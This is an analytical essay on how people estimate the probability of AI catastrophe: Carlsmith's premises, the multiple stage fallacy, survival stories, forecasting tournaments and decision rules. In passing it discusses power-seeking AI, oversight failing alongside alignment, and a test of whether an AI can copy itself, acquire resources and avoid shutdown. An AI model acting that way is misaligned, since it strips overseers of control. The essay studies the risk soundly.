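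His reasons are more informative than his figures. He gives alignment difficulty only 40%, partly because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems, unless a system is actively hiding them. He also thinks it may be quite easy to train away many tendencies to seek power, if people control what a system can do and where they use it. He gives a 35% chance that power-seeking never does a trillion dollars of damage, largely because he expects smaller accidents to happen first and people to respond to them. He considers disempowerment less likely than damage on that scale, because a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of the defeat of everyone.

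A reader can accept most of this argument and still get a very different answer. If each of the six premises has a probability of 0.9, the product is 53%. At 0.8 it is 26%, and at 0.65 it is 8%. Few people could say with confidence whether a claim about the politics of the 2050s deserves 0.8 or 0.65, but choosing one over the other for all six premises changes the risk more than threefold. Carlsmith's own six probabilities multiply to about 5%, the same as six premises at 0.61 each. Raising each to 0.68 would double the result to 10%.

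Someone who thinks events since 2021 have settled the first two premises can set both to 100%. If the other four figures stay the same, the risk comes to 9.9%. This is close to Carlsmith's revised estimate, though he doesn't say he reached it this way.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that people who estimate the probability of a claim by splitting it into many steps tend to get a figure that is far too low. He calls this the *multiple stage fallacy*, and Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes his explanation. People forget to judge each step as if all the earlier ones had already happened, or they remember but don't change their minds enough. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also tend to give every step a middling probability, so listing enough steps can make any event look improbable. Yudkowsky's example is the statistician Nate Silver, who listed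 six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination might fail. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages by what he believed before Trump had won anything, when he should have asked what he would believe if Trump kept winning.

The effect can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping AI safe is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening once the previous one has happened. If it is easy, each has a 30% chance. The probability of catastrophe is then half of 53% plus half of 0.07%, or about 27%. Someone who doesn't know whether the problem is hard might reasonably give each step 60%, multiply, and get about 5%. That is too low because each step that happens is evidence that the problem is hard, so the probabilities should rise from 60% for the first step to 75%, 84%, 88%,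 89% and finally 90%.

Carlsmith's figures don't climb like this. That proves little, because his premises are about different things, and he tried to judge each as if the earlier ones were true. He lists Yudkowsky's worries himself. As a check, he restated the argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He acknowledges that this is a weak check, because he had already spent a long time with the longer version.

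Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, made the objection more bluntly in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum post in which Carlsmith had shared an early version of his report. Bensinger pointed out that giving disaster a 5% chance means being 95% confident that it won't happen. He thought disaster appeared to be coming, and that if it was, careful study shouldn't leave anyone 95% sure that it wasn't. He granted that people can study some questions for months and rightly end up 95% sure that the answer is no, for example when many things would all have to go wrong. So the disagreement is about whether catastrophe requires many things to go wrong or happens unless people prevent it.

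Carlsmith replied that people who don't split a claim up may not notice how many things it requires. He also doubted that more than half of the risk came from cases in which one of his premises was false. If half did, the total would double to about 10%. This is a useful limit on the error from overlooking other routes, if one trusts his judgement of them. It doesn't limit the error from failing to update enough on earlier premises when estimating later ones.

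Kaufman had himself estimated the odds that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that someone can later revive them) would work, and Yudkowsky called the result an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman answered that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had no motive to pile up obstacles because he had wanted cryonics to work. He admits that it is hard to imagine a world where several surprising things have already happened, and that his first version included so many "other" categories that they together made up a 75% chance of failure. He still recommends the method because businesses routinely use it to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something. It works well for them because they can count how many people reach each stage, but nobody has counts for any of the later stages of an AI catastrophe.

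*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out the opposite mistake. When someone lists alternative routes to a catastrophe, the tendency to give each one a middling probability can exaggerate the risk. A worried person can always think of a few more routes, and each one raises the total.

Estimates can depend on whether the listed steps lead to disaster or to safety, as well as on how many there are. According to *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith's argument prompts readers to think about how to avoid a catastrophe rather than how to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely, which may bias their estimates of the risk downwards. For example, someone who gives 80% to every step in any list will put the risk at 26% if the list has six steps to disaster, but at 74% if it has six steps to safety, all of them necessary.

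### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways in which humanity might come through. They describe four:

- *Technical plateau.* The science turns out to be too hard, and AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- *Cultural plateau.* Humanity bans research that would make AI that powerful.
- *Alignment.* Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
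- *Oversight.* Some systems would destroy humanity, but people can reliably detect them and switch them off.

They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, a common picture in accident prevention. Each layer of protection has holes, and an accident happens only when something gets through every layer. The probability of doom is the product of each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier layers have failed. If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of holding, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

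Cappelen and his co-authors hope that this will shift the burden of proof. Critics of AI risk usually look for flaws in stories of destruction, but they would then have to tell a story of survival and defend it. Each story has its own difficulties. A ban, for instance, would have to last for thousands of years, the period they consider, while every country was tempted to break it. They argue that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out a significant risk. For a risk below 1%, each of the four layers needs a better than 68% chance of holding after the others have failed, which is not outlandish for one layer but is a lot to assume for all four.

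Thinking in terms of survival stories is helpful, but the arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, since in both cases catastrophe requires several things to happen and one multiplies their probabilities. Carlsmith says that his figure is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, adds that survival stories give an upper bound, because humanity might survive in a way that isn't on the list, such as in a world with many superhuman systems where the well-behaved ones restrain the rest. Dung recommends using both methods together.

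Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound but think it is close to the truth. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. If you list the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels, you are unlikely to miss the real one. But people know these reasons because they have been to many parties, and nobody has seen a civilisation deal with superintelligence. The two bounds are sure to contain the true figure only if the guesses behind them are right. Carlsmith's also covers only the years to 2070, while the survival stories cover millennia.

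Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how easily the 6.25% figure changes. If people can only oversee powerful AI by using other AI, oversight will tend to fail whenever alignment does. Grossi supposes that half of the possible oversight methods depend on aligned AI. Oversight then has only a 25% chance of holding once alignment has failed, and the risk rises to 9.4%. (He calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.) If some of the remaining methods amount to a research ban, which has also failed by this point, the risk becomes 10.4%.

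Grossi then adds a layer for survival stories that nobody has thought of. Giving it a 50% chance halves the original figure to 3.1%. If the new layer contains four separate stories at 50% each, the risk falls to 0.39%. The estimate has changed by a factor of 27, although he has learned nothing about AI and has given every option an even chance throughout. Counting goals raised the same problem of how to divide up the possibilities.

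The layers can also weaken one another. After accidents at nuclear power stations, countries cut back on nuclear research, and Grossi mentions the argument that this left today's reactors older and less safe than they might have been. A ban on AI research that eventually failed might likewise leave people with outdated methods for overseeing a powerful system. A single probability for each layer can account for this only if whoever supplies it has thought of the connection.

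### What the spread of answers shows

Both methods combine a handful of judgements into one figure, so people who start with different judgements will get different figures even if their arithmetic is correct. An estimate of 5% calculated from guesses about six premises is therefore no better supported than the weakest guess, but it has the advantage of showing critics which guess to dispute.

Some estimates are still worse than others. An estimate is wrong if it contradicts the same person's other estimates, as with the woman and the cyberattack, or if it comes from multiplying the probabilities of related steps as though they were independent. Evidence can also count against the probability given to a single premise. Anyone who gave the premise about incentives a 20% probability today would have to account for what companies already spend on AI.

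Extreme estimates also require more knowledge than moderate ones. Using only the four survival stories, someone who puts the risk at one in a million must believe that each layer has about a 97% chance of holding after all the earlier ones have failed. Someone who puts the risk at 99% must give each layer about a 0.25% chance. Either could be right, and the optimist could name more layers and so need less confidence in each. But both are claiming to know a great deal about science, politics and machines that don't yet exist. Two careful people who put the risk at 3% and 30% are claiming much less, and perhaps neither can show that the other is mistaken.

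### Credences given as ranges

If a method doesn't produce a single number, a forecaster can give a range instead. Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise and found that the result varied between about 1% and 40%, though in the forum discussion he had put the low end at 0.1%. His preferred estimate moved between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. Such ranges widen quickly when probabilities are multiplied. If each of six premises could have a probability anywhere from 50% to 80%, the product could be anywhere from 1.6% to 26%.

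A range may describe how uncertain someone is about the right figure. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates spreads probability over many possible values for the steps and gets a best estimate of about 1.6%. He warns that "means are misleading" and would rather readers looked at the whole spread, which shows that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the risk is 0.1% and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 50%. The mean, about 5%, hides the fact that the most likely figure is tiny, but it is also this person's actual credence in a catastrophe. They believe both that we probably live in a safe world and that there is a one in twenty chance that we all die. Quoting only the first belief would be at least as misleading as quoting the mean.

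Giving this kind of range requires some account of what "the right figure" is, since a catastrophe will either happen or not. Carlsmith suggests one in passing when he imagines being uncertain about what his credence would be after six more months of thought.

Other people use a range because they don't think any one number inside it fits their evidence better than the rest. Philosophers call this an *imprecise credence*. The bettor who declined every price between $10 and $60 for the fusion ticket had one. New evidence changes every number in the range. If a range runs from 1% to 40% and someone observes something twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, the new range runs from about 2% to 57%, which is higher but no closer to a single figure.

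A range is more honest than a made-up 10%, but its ends also need defending, including why it starts at 1% and not 0.1%. Grossi thinks that because nobody can estimate the chance of a survival story no one has thought of, people probably can't justify even a range, only a figure that depends on an assumption about such stories. But someone who responds by allowing every value between 0% and 100% can't learn from any evidence short of proof. Every value would still be allowed after the attack on Hugging Face, and also after a decade of perfect behaviour. To learn from evidence, they have to rule out some values before they look at it.

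## How long-range forecasts and warnings have turned out

People who want to narrow a wide range of credences can look at how earlier forecasters did. If warnings of disaster nearly always turned out wrong, or if experts' forecasts 25 years ahead were no better than guesses, an estimate of the risk of catastrophe from AI would deserve little weight. But most discussions of the record cover only a few famous mistakes.

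### Famous mistakes on both sides

In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while farmers can add only a fixed amount to the food supply in that time. At those rates, the ratio of population to food would reach 512 to 10 after 225 years. Malthus expected hunger, disease and vice to keep numbers below that, and he predicted that population would always press against the food supply and keep most people poor. World population has since grown from about one billion to more than eight, and the average person eats considerably better. Farmers raised their yields much faster than Malthus thought possible, and as countries grew richer, families had fewer children.

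In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the American biologist Paul Ehrlich made a bolder, dated forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. Famines that decade, including those in Bangladesh and Cambodia, killed a few million people.

Reassurances have failed just as badly. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said in a speech that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, and American atomic bombs destroyed two cities less than twelve years after the speech. Rutherford was right that the method he was discussing, firing particles at atoms, used far more energy than it produced, but like Michelson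 he gave too little weight to discoveries that nobody had made yet.

Anyone can compile a list like this for either side. A critic of AI warnings can cite Malthus and Ehrlich, and a defender can cite Rutherford, or H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. People pick these cases because of how they ended, so the lists don't show how often alarms or reassurances are wrong. Ten failed alarms might be ten out of ten or ten out of a thousand. A list of past forecasts of human extinction can contain only failures, because nobody would be left to write it if one had come true.

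A single test of a forecast can mislead, even if the test is fair. In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would cost more, after inflation, ten years later. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich lost the bet. Simon's admirers still cite it, but economists who later checked the same bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won in most of them.

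### Why most old forecasts cannot be scored

In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser sought better evidence than anecdotes by looking for past exercises in which people had forecast at least ten years ahead. He concluded that it was hard to learn much from those exercises.

Many of the forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964 someone predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they would have to be. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check. The actual population was about 6.1 billion. But even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody collected the right data. To score a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, researchers had two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them covered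 only people 15 or older.

Most forecasters also didn't say how confident they were. Someone who is right half the time has done well if she claimed 50% confidence and badly if she claimed 90%. A forecaster can also get a perfect record by predicting only the obvious, and we usually can't tell how hard the questions were because nobody recorded what a simple method, such as extending the current trend, would have predicted.

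Muehlhauser adds that the forecasters often had little reason to be careful, since hardly anyone planned to check their answers. Even when one group did better than another, the studies rarely showed why, so it is unclear whether the result would hold for other people and questions. He commissioned a new study, with a target of at least 400 long-range forecasts, but had trouble learning from that too.

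### Forecasts scored after 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts in 1988 and 1997 that avoid most of these problems. The last ones came due in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 did in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, and conduct a test explosion to confirm it, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated how likely various borders were to change through war, negotiation or secession. Four people in the 1988 group and eleven in the 1997 group specialized in nuclear weapons, and nine in the 1997 group specialized in border disputes. The rest were highly educated generalists.

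Tetlock and colleagues scored each forecast with the *Brier score*,

(*f* − *x*)²,

where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Event | Years ahead | How often it happened | Score for always predicting no change | Generalists' score | Specialists' score |
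|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear power | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear power | 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear power | 25 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border change | 5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border change | 10 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Border change | 25 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear specialists forecast proliferation better than the generalists. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists. They weren't simply overpredicting, since events to which they gave more than a 50% chance failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. In forecasts about borders, being a specialist made no significant difference.

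Accuracy fell in both areas as forecasts extended further ahead, but error grew two and a half times as fast for border forecasts as for nuclear ones. If error keeps growing along the curve that Tetlock and colleagues fitted, border forecasts a little more than 50 years ahead would be no better than always saying 50%, while the specialists' nuclear forecasts would still be better at 100 years. These are long extrapolations from forecasts at only three time horizons.

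The study has other limitations. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in the period, so the specialists' advantage depends heavily on three countries. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving questions to give long-range forecasters a fair chance. The study shows that people can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead, but it can't show how often they succeed.

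Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the specialists may have succeeded because they needed to answer only a few questions: whether a country had an active weapons programme, whether it felt its existence was threatened, and whether reassurance or outside pressure could change its mind. Nobody has a similar short list for AI catastrophe that past cases have shown to work.

In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear specialists put it at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while generalists said 13% and 18%. Nobody used one in either period, so the specialists have the better score. But a nuclear war before 2007 would have given the generalists the better score, and no one knows whether the risk was low in those years or the world was lucky. The two groups gave almost the same longer-range forecasts, about 30% within 50 years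 and 40% within 100, so the specialists' better record doesn't help anyone choose between those forecasts.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor cited. It asked 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people who had been unusually accurate on short-range questions) about the risk of human extinction. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants argued in teams for months, but neither group persuaded the other much.

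The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward good answers to the long-range questions, so they rewarded people for predicting what other skilled participants would say. This encourages accuracy only if those other participants are accurate. A question's wording can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5% when they were asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds of "1 in X".

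By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both experts and superforecasters had badly underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening so soon, and superforecasters 2.3%. Averaged across the olympiad and three tests of AI systems' mathematics, knowledge and reading, experts had given the actual results a probability of about 25%, and superforecasters about 10%.

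The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by about twice as much as the superforecasters did. Perhaps people who work on a technology expect more from it, which happened to be right for AI. If so, the AI experts' better score is weak evidence that they also understand the danger better.

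Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but the typical participant didn't beat a formula that extended current trends or one that predicted no change. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than the typical individual. More importantly for forecasts of extinction, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and the probabilities they gave for any of the long-run risks.

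### Eight weeks of argument

Participants in the tournament may have had too many questions to discuss to work out why they disagreed about AI. The institute tested this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the researchers brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The two sides read, wrote and talked for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

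The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to greater political and public attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics said. The narrow definition of existential catastrophe covered extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, but not a future in which a large population permanently loses control of its affairs.

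Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding isn't a good explanation for the gap. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. Each group gave a median probability of about 90% that AI would exceed human thinking in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow and how quickly. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinctions of large mammals after humans arrived on most continents. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%, much closer than their estimates for this century.

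Rosenberg and colleagues also had the participants look for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. If they are right, most of the disagreement will remain in 2030, whatever happens before then.

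### The newest panel

The institute now also surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month, in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. One advantage of a panel is that it can show people changing their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the summer of 2025 with those the same people gave in April and May 2026. They had rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Experts moved from an average of 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89, so the superforecasters have nearly caught up. The median expert puts the arrival of artificial general intelligence at 2050, if it comes this century, and the median superforecaster at 2047. (The definition is demanding: a system must outperform 90% of professionals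 in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.)

The panel may still be underestimating AI. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model on record could complete software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours, succeeding four times out of five. The median expert on the panel expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours.

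In the next round, the panel gave its 10% estimate for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, if progress is rapid up to 2030. On the same assumption, the median expert estimates were 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050, and 15% for a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. These experts also see possible benefits from rapid progress. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on the August 2026 round, mentions a ten-year jump in life expectancy as one of them.

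Panels have their own problems with wording. In an early question, the institute asked panellists which of several scenarios other panellists would later say had come true, and at first it presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. Critics, including titotal in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that these can be very different. For example, someone could be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 30% of the panel to call it slow. The institute corrected its report.

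### What accuracy on short questions can show

A good record on short-range questions is evidence that someone weighs evidence sensibly, doesn't exaggerate, and can be trusted on the parts of an argument that resemble those questions. Someone who foresaw the olympiad result deserves more trust about how soon AI will outdo people at research, and those who missed it should expect faster progress than they did before. In one survey during the tournament, superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, but it rose to 1% on the assumption that human-level or similarly transformative AI arrives by 2070. If they underestimated the speed of AI progress, then by their own estimates they should raise their forecast about fourfold, which would still leave it well below the experts' 3%.

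Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about forecasting records still apply to whether a superintelligence would turn on people and whether people could stop it, since none of the 38 questions was about anything similar. The tournament showed no sign that accuracy leads people to one view of the long-run risks, although with only 38 questions it could have missed a modest relationship.

Waiting until 2100 wouldn't settle the dispute between the two groups. If AI hasn't caused extinction by then, the likelihood ratio will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.03, because they gave that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the experts gave it 97%. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would then give the superforecasters' a 50.7% chance and the experts' 49.3%. For the estimates of 20% and 0.12% in the debate study, the ratio would be about 1.25, which is still weak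 evidence. Extinction would strongly favour the higher estimates, but no one would be alive to compare the forecasts.

Questions about smaller disasters are more useful because people will be able to score the answers. On the panel's question about an AI event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance and the experts gave 62%. Scoring such forecasts will require attention to their exact wording, though. The panel also gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not fulfil the forecast, because both models were already on the market and the forecast covered only initial releases.

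### Warnings that people acted on

A forecast can also turn out false because people acted on it. Anyone who counts such a *self-defeating forecast* as a false alarm will think that warnings are less reliable than they are.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere, release chlorine and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987 and later phased them out almost completely. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. Measurements supported the warning, so the recovery isn't a sign that it was mistaken. In 1985 British researchers reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Two years later, researchers using instruments on aircraft found that ozone was low exactly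 where reactive chlorine was high. After countries cut production, chlorine in the stratosphere peaked and began to fall. Molina and Rowland hadn't foreseen the Antarctic hole, so in that respect the danger was worse than they had said.

The warnings about the year 2000 computer problem are harder to judge. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers warned that on 1 January 2000 these programs would treat the year as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Either the repairs worked or the danger was never very great. The calm outcome is weak evidence for deciding between these explanations because it was likely under both. For example, if the probability of a calm New Year was 90% if the warnings were right and people made repairs, and 100% if the warnings were wrong, someone who started with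 a 50% credence in the warnings should lower it only to about 47%.

Better evidence comes from countries that did less to prepare. Italy and Russia spent relatively little and had few failures, which suggests that at least the worst warnings were exaggerated. But they depended less on computers than the United States did, and they could use software its makers had already repaired. The fairest test is to set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a system. Engineers did this before 2000 and found real faults. One fault they missed caused a computer at a Sheffield hospital to get mothers' ages wrong and misstate the risk of Down's syndrome in more than 150 pregnancies. So the engineers were right that unrepaired programs would fail, but this doesn't show that the failures would have spread and brought down power grids or banks, as the most pessimistic of them expected.

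Not every failed warning can be defended by saying that people heeded it. Ehrlich said that hundreds of millions would starve whatever anyone did, but agricultural scientists bred wheat and rice that gave far bigger harvests and helped to prevent famine in the 1970s. Their success refutes his forecast. The defence doesn't work for Malthus either, since he thought farmers could not raise output so quickly. It applies only partly to Snow, because governments took only part of the advice on which his warning depended.

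If governments halt the development of superintelligence and no catastrophe follows, both sides will claim to have been right. People would learn almost nothing from the calm, just as they learned almost nothing from it in January 2000. They could learn more by testing weaker systems where a failure would do no harm, comparing models that had received a safety measure with otherwise identical ones that hadn't. If only the models without the measure failed in the way the warning described, that would support the warning's account of the danger. People would learn much less about how far the danger would have spread, which is also still disputed about the year 2000.

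## How to act on a possibility without a reliable probability

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI before anyone can run most of those tests, and continuing as before is also a decision. In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander disagreed about how to make such decisions when nobody knows what will happen.

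### Cowen and Alexander

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argues that nobody can foresee the longer-term results of a radical new technology. When printing began, no one had any real idea of what it would bring, which by his account included the scientific revolution and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also thinks that people who argue about the danger for long enough talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe how everything goes wrong than how a complicated society keeps working.

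Cowen concludes that "we should take the plunge" with AI, because Americans face an unpredictable future even if they hold it back. They have lived for decades with two unusual advantages, their country's dominance and an absence of radical technological change, and he thinks this period is ending whatever they do about AI. He expects readers to object that they wouldn't board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and he answers that staying on the ground isn't possible. He argues that holding AI back may gain them nothing, while going ahead will at least bring cheap intelligence, some help against other existential risks and perhaps a longer spell of American leadership. He also supports research on alignment and has funded some of it.

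In the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander summarizes the fallacy as "we have no idea what will happen, therefore it'll be fine". He asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. People wouldn't know what to expect, but they would still see reason to worry.

Alexander tries three ways to repair Cowen's argument and finds a problem with each. Cowen may mean that disasters of this kind are rare, since people have made about a hundred major inventions since farming began and none has killed everyone. But Alexander says that about a dozen times in human ancestry, a more intelligent species has appeared and wiped out the one before it. (Some of those species lived alongside each other for a very long time, but he only needs to show that different comparisons give different answers.) Cowen might instead mean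 that extinction is one possibility out of a hundred and so has a 1% chance. By that reasoning, anyone could lower the estimated danger from the alien starship by thinking of more things the aliens might want. Or he may mean that people should ignore a danger until somebody proves it. Some doctors did this when they said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, although nobody had yet studied whether it did.

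Alexander is right that Cowen can't infer "extinction is unlikely" from "every scenario is unlikely". Any particular sequence of 20 coin tosses has a chance of about one in a million, but the chance of at least ten heads is 59%, because many different sequences have at least ten heads. Extinction could likewise happen in many ways, and Cowen's agnosticism doesn't establish their combined probability.

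Alexander says much less about the better part of Cowen's essay, his reply to the plane objection. Cowen doesn't need to show that AI is safe if he can show that stopping is no safer. But that argument relies on three forecasts of his own: that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, that China will take the lead if America waits, and that no international cooperation is possible. Someone who is agnostic about the results of radical change isn't entitled to these forecasts. The last already looks too strong. Amodei (2026) mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though that is far less than an agreement to limit AI.

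Ignorance doesn't supply a probability. Alexander says that anyone totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it 50%. By that rule, someone who knew nothing about AI would give 50% each to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little", for an impossible total of 150%. (His own estimate of extinction at the time, 33%, came from years of thinking about the question, not from this rule.) Ignorance is therefore no reason to prefer deploying AI to stopping it, or the reverse, but it is a reason to find out more, provided that this takes little time or money and people can still act on what they learn.

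### Four rules for one choice

Suppose a company has built a system far more capable than any before it. The company can deploy the system now, delay deployment for a year to test it, or stop permanently. The numbers below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| Option | If the system is safe | If the system is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 100 | −1,000 |
| Delay for tests | 80 | −200 |
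| Stop | 0 | 0 |

Delay reduces the benefits by a fifth. The −200 is based on the assumption that tests catch four out of five dangerous systems. The company abandons those four, for a score of 0, and the one that the tests miss does the full damage.

**Maximize expected value.** The company takes its best-guess credence *p* that the system is dangerous, and weights each result by its probability:

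- Deploy now: 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 100 − 1,100*p*
- Delay for tests: 80(1 − *p*) − 200*p* = 80 − 280*p*
- Stop: 0

Deploying is best if *p* is below about 2.4%, delaying is best from there to about 29%, and stopping is best above that. Published estimates of the risk from AI fall in all three ranges. The company would deploy if it used the superforecasters' 0.38%, delay if it used the surveyed researchers' median of 10%, and stop if it used Soares's figure of over 50%. The rule uses everything the company knows, but the company can't defend its decision without defending its estimate of *p*.

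**Avoiding the worst outcome** means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst results of the three options are −1,000, −200 and 0, so under this rule the company should stop, even if the chance of danger is one in a billion. That makes the rule hard to follow in practice. The answer also depends on which outcomes are listed. If stopping could leave the field to a careless rival, its worst result might also be −1,000. If delaying carries the same danger, all three options tie and the rule doesn't settle the choice.

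**One approach is to take precautions once the evidence reaches a threshold.** In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The declaration doesn't specify how much evidence justifies acting. A stricter version could require a mechanism whose first steps people have observed, which is roughly what makes a danger plausible enough to investigate. A company would be allowed to deploy a technology unless the evidence reached that threshold. It would then have to delay if tests could deal with the danger, and stop if they couldn't.

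This rule requires no probability of catastrophe, and it screens out invented dangers, much as Hansson's tests do. But someone has to choose the threshold, and in doing so decides how much risk to accept. The rule also fails for a danger that gives no warning. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that AI systems will seem manageable until one can kill everyone, the decisive evidence will come too late.

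A company that can't settle on one probability can choose an option that does acceptably well across a range of them. For example, Carlsmith's low and high values for his premises gave probabilities of catastrophe between about 1% and 40%. The company could compare its options at both ends of that range and choose one that isn't far short of the best at either end.

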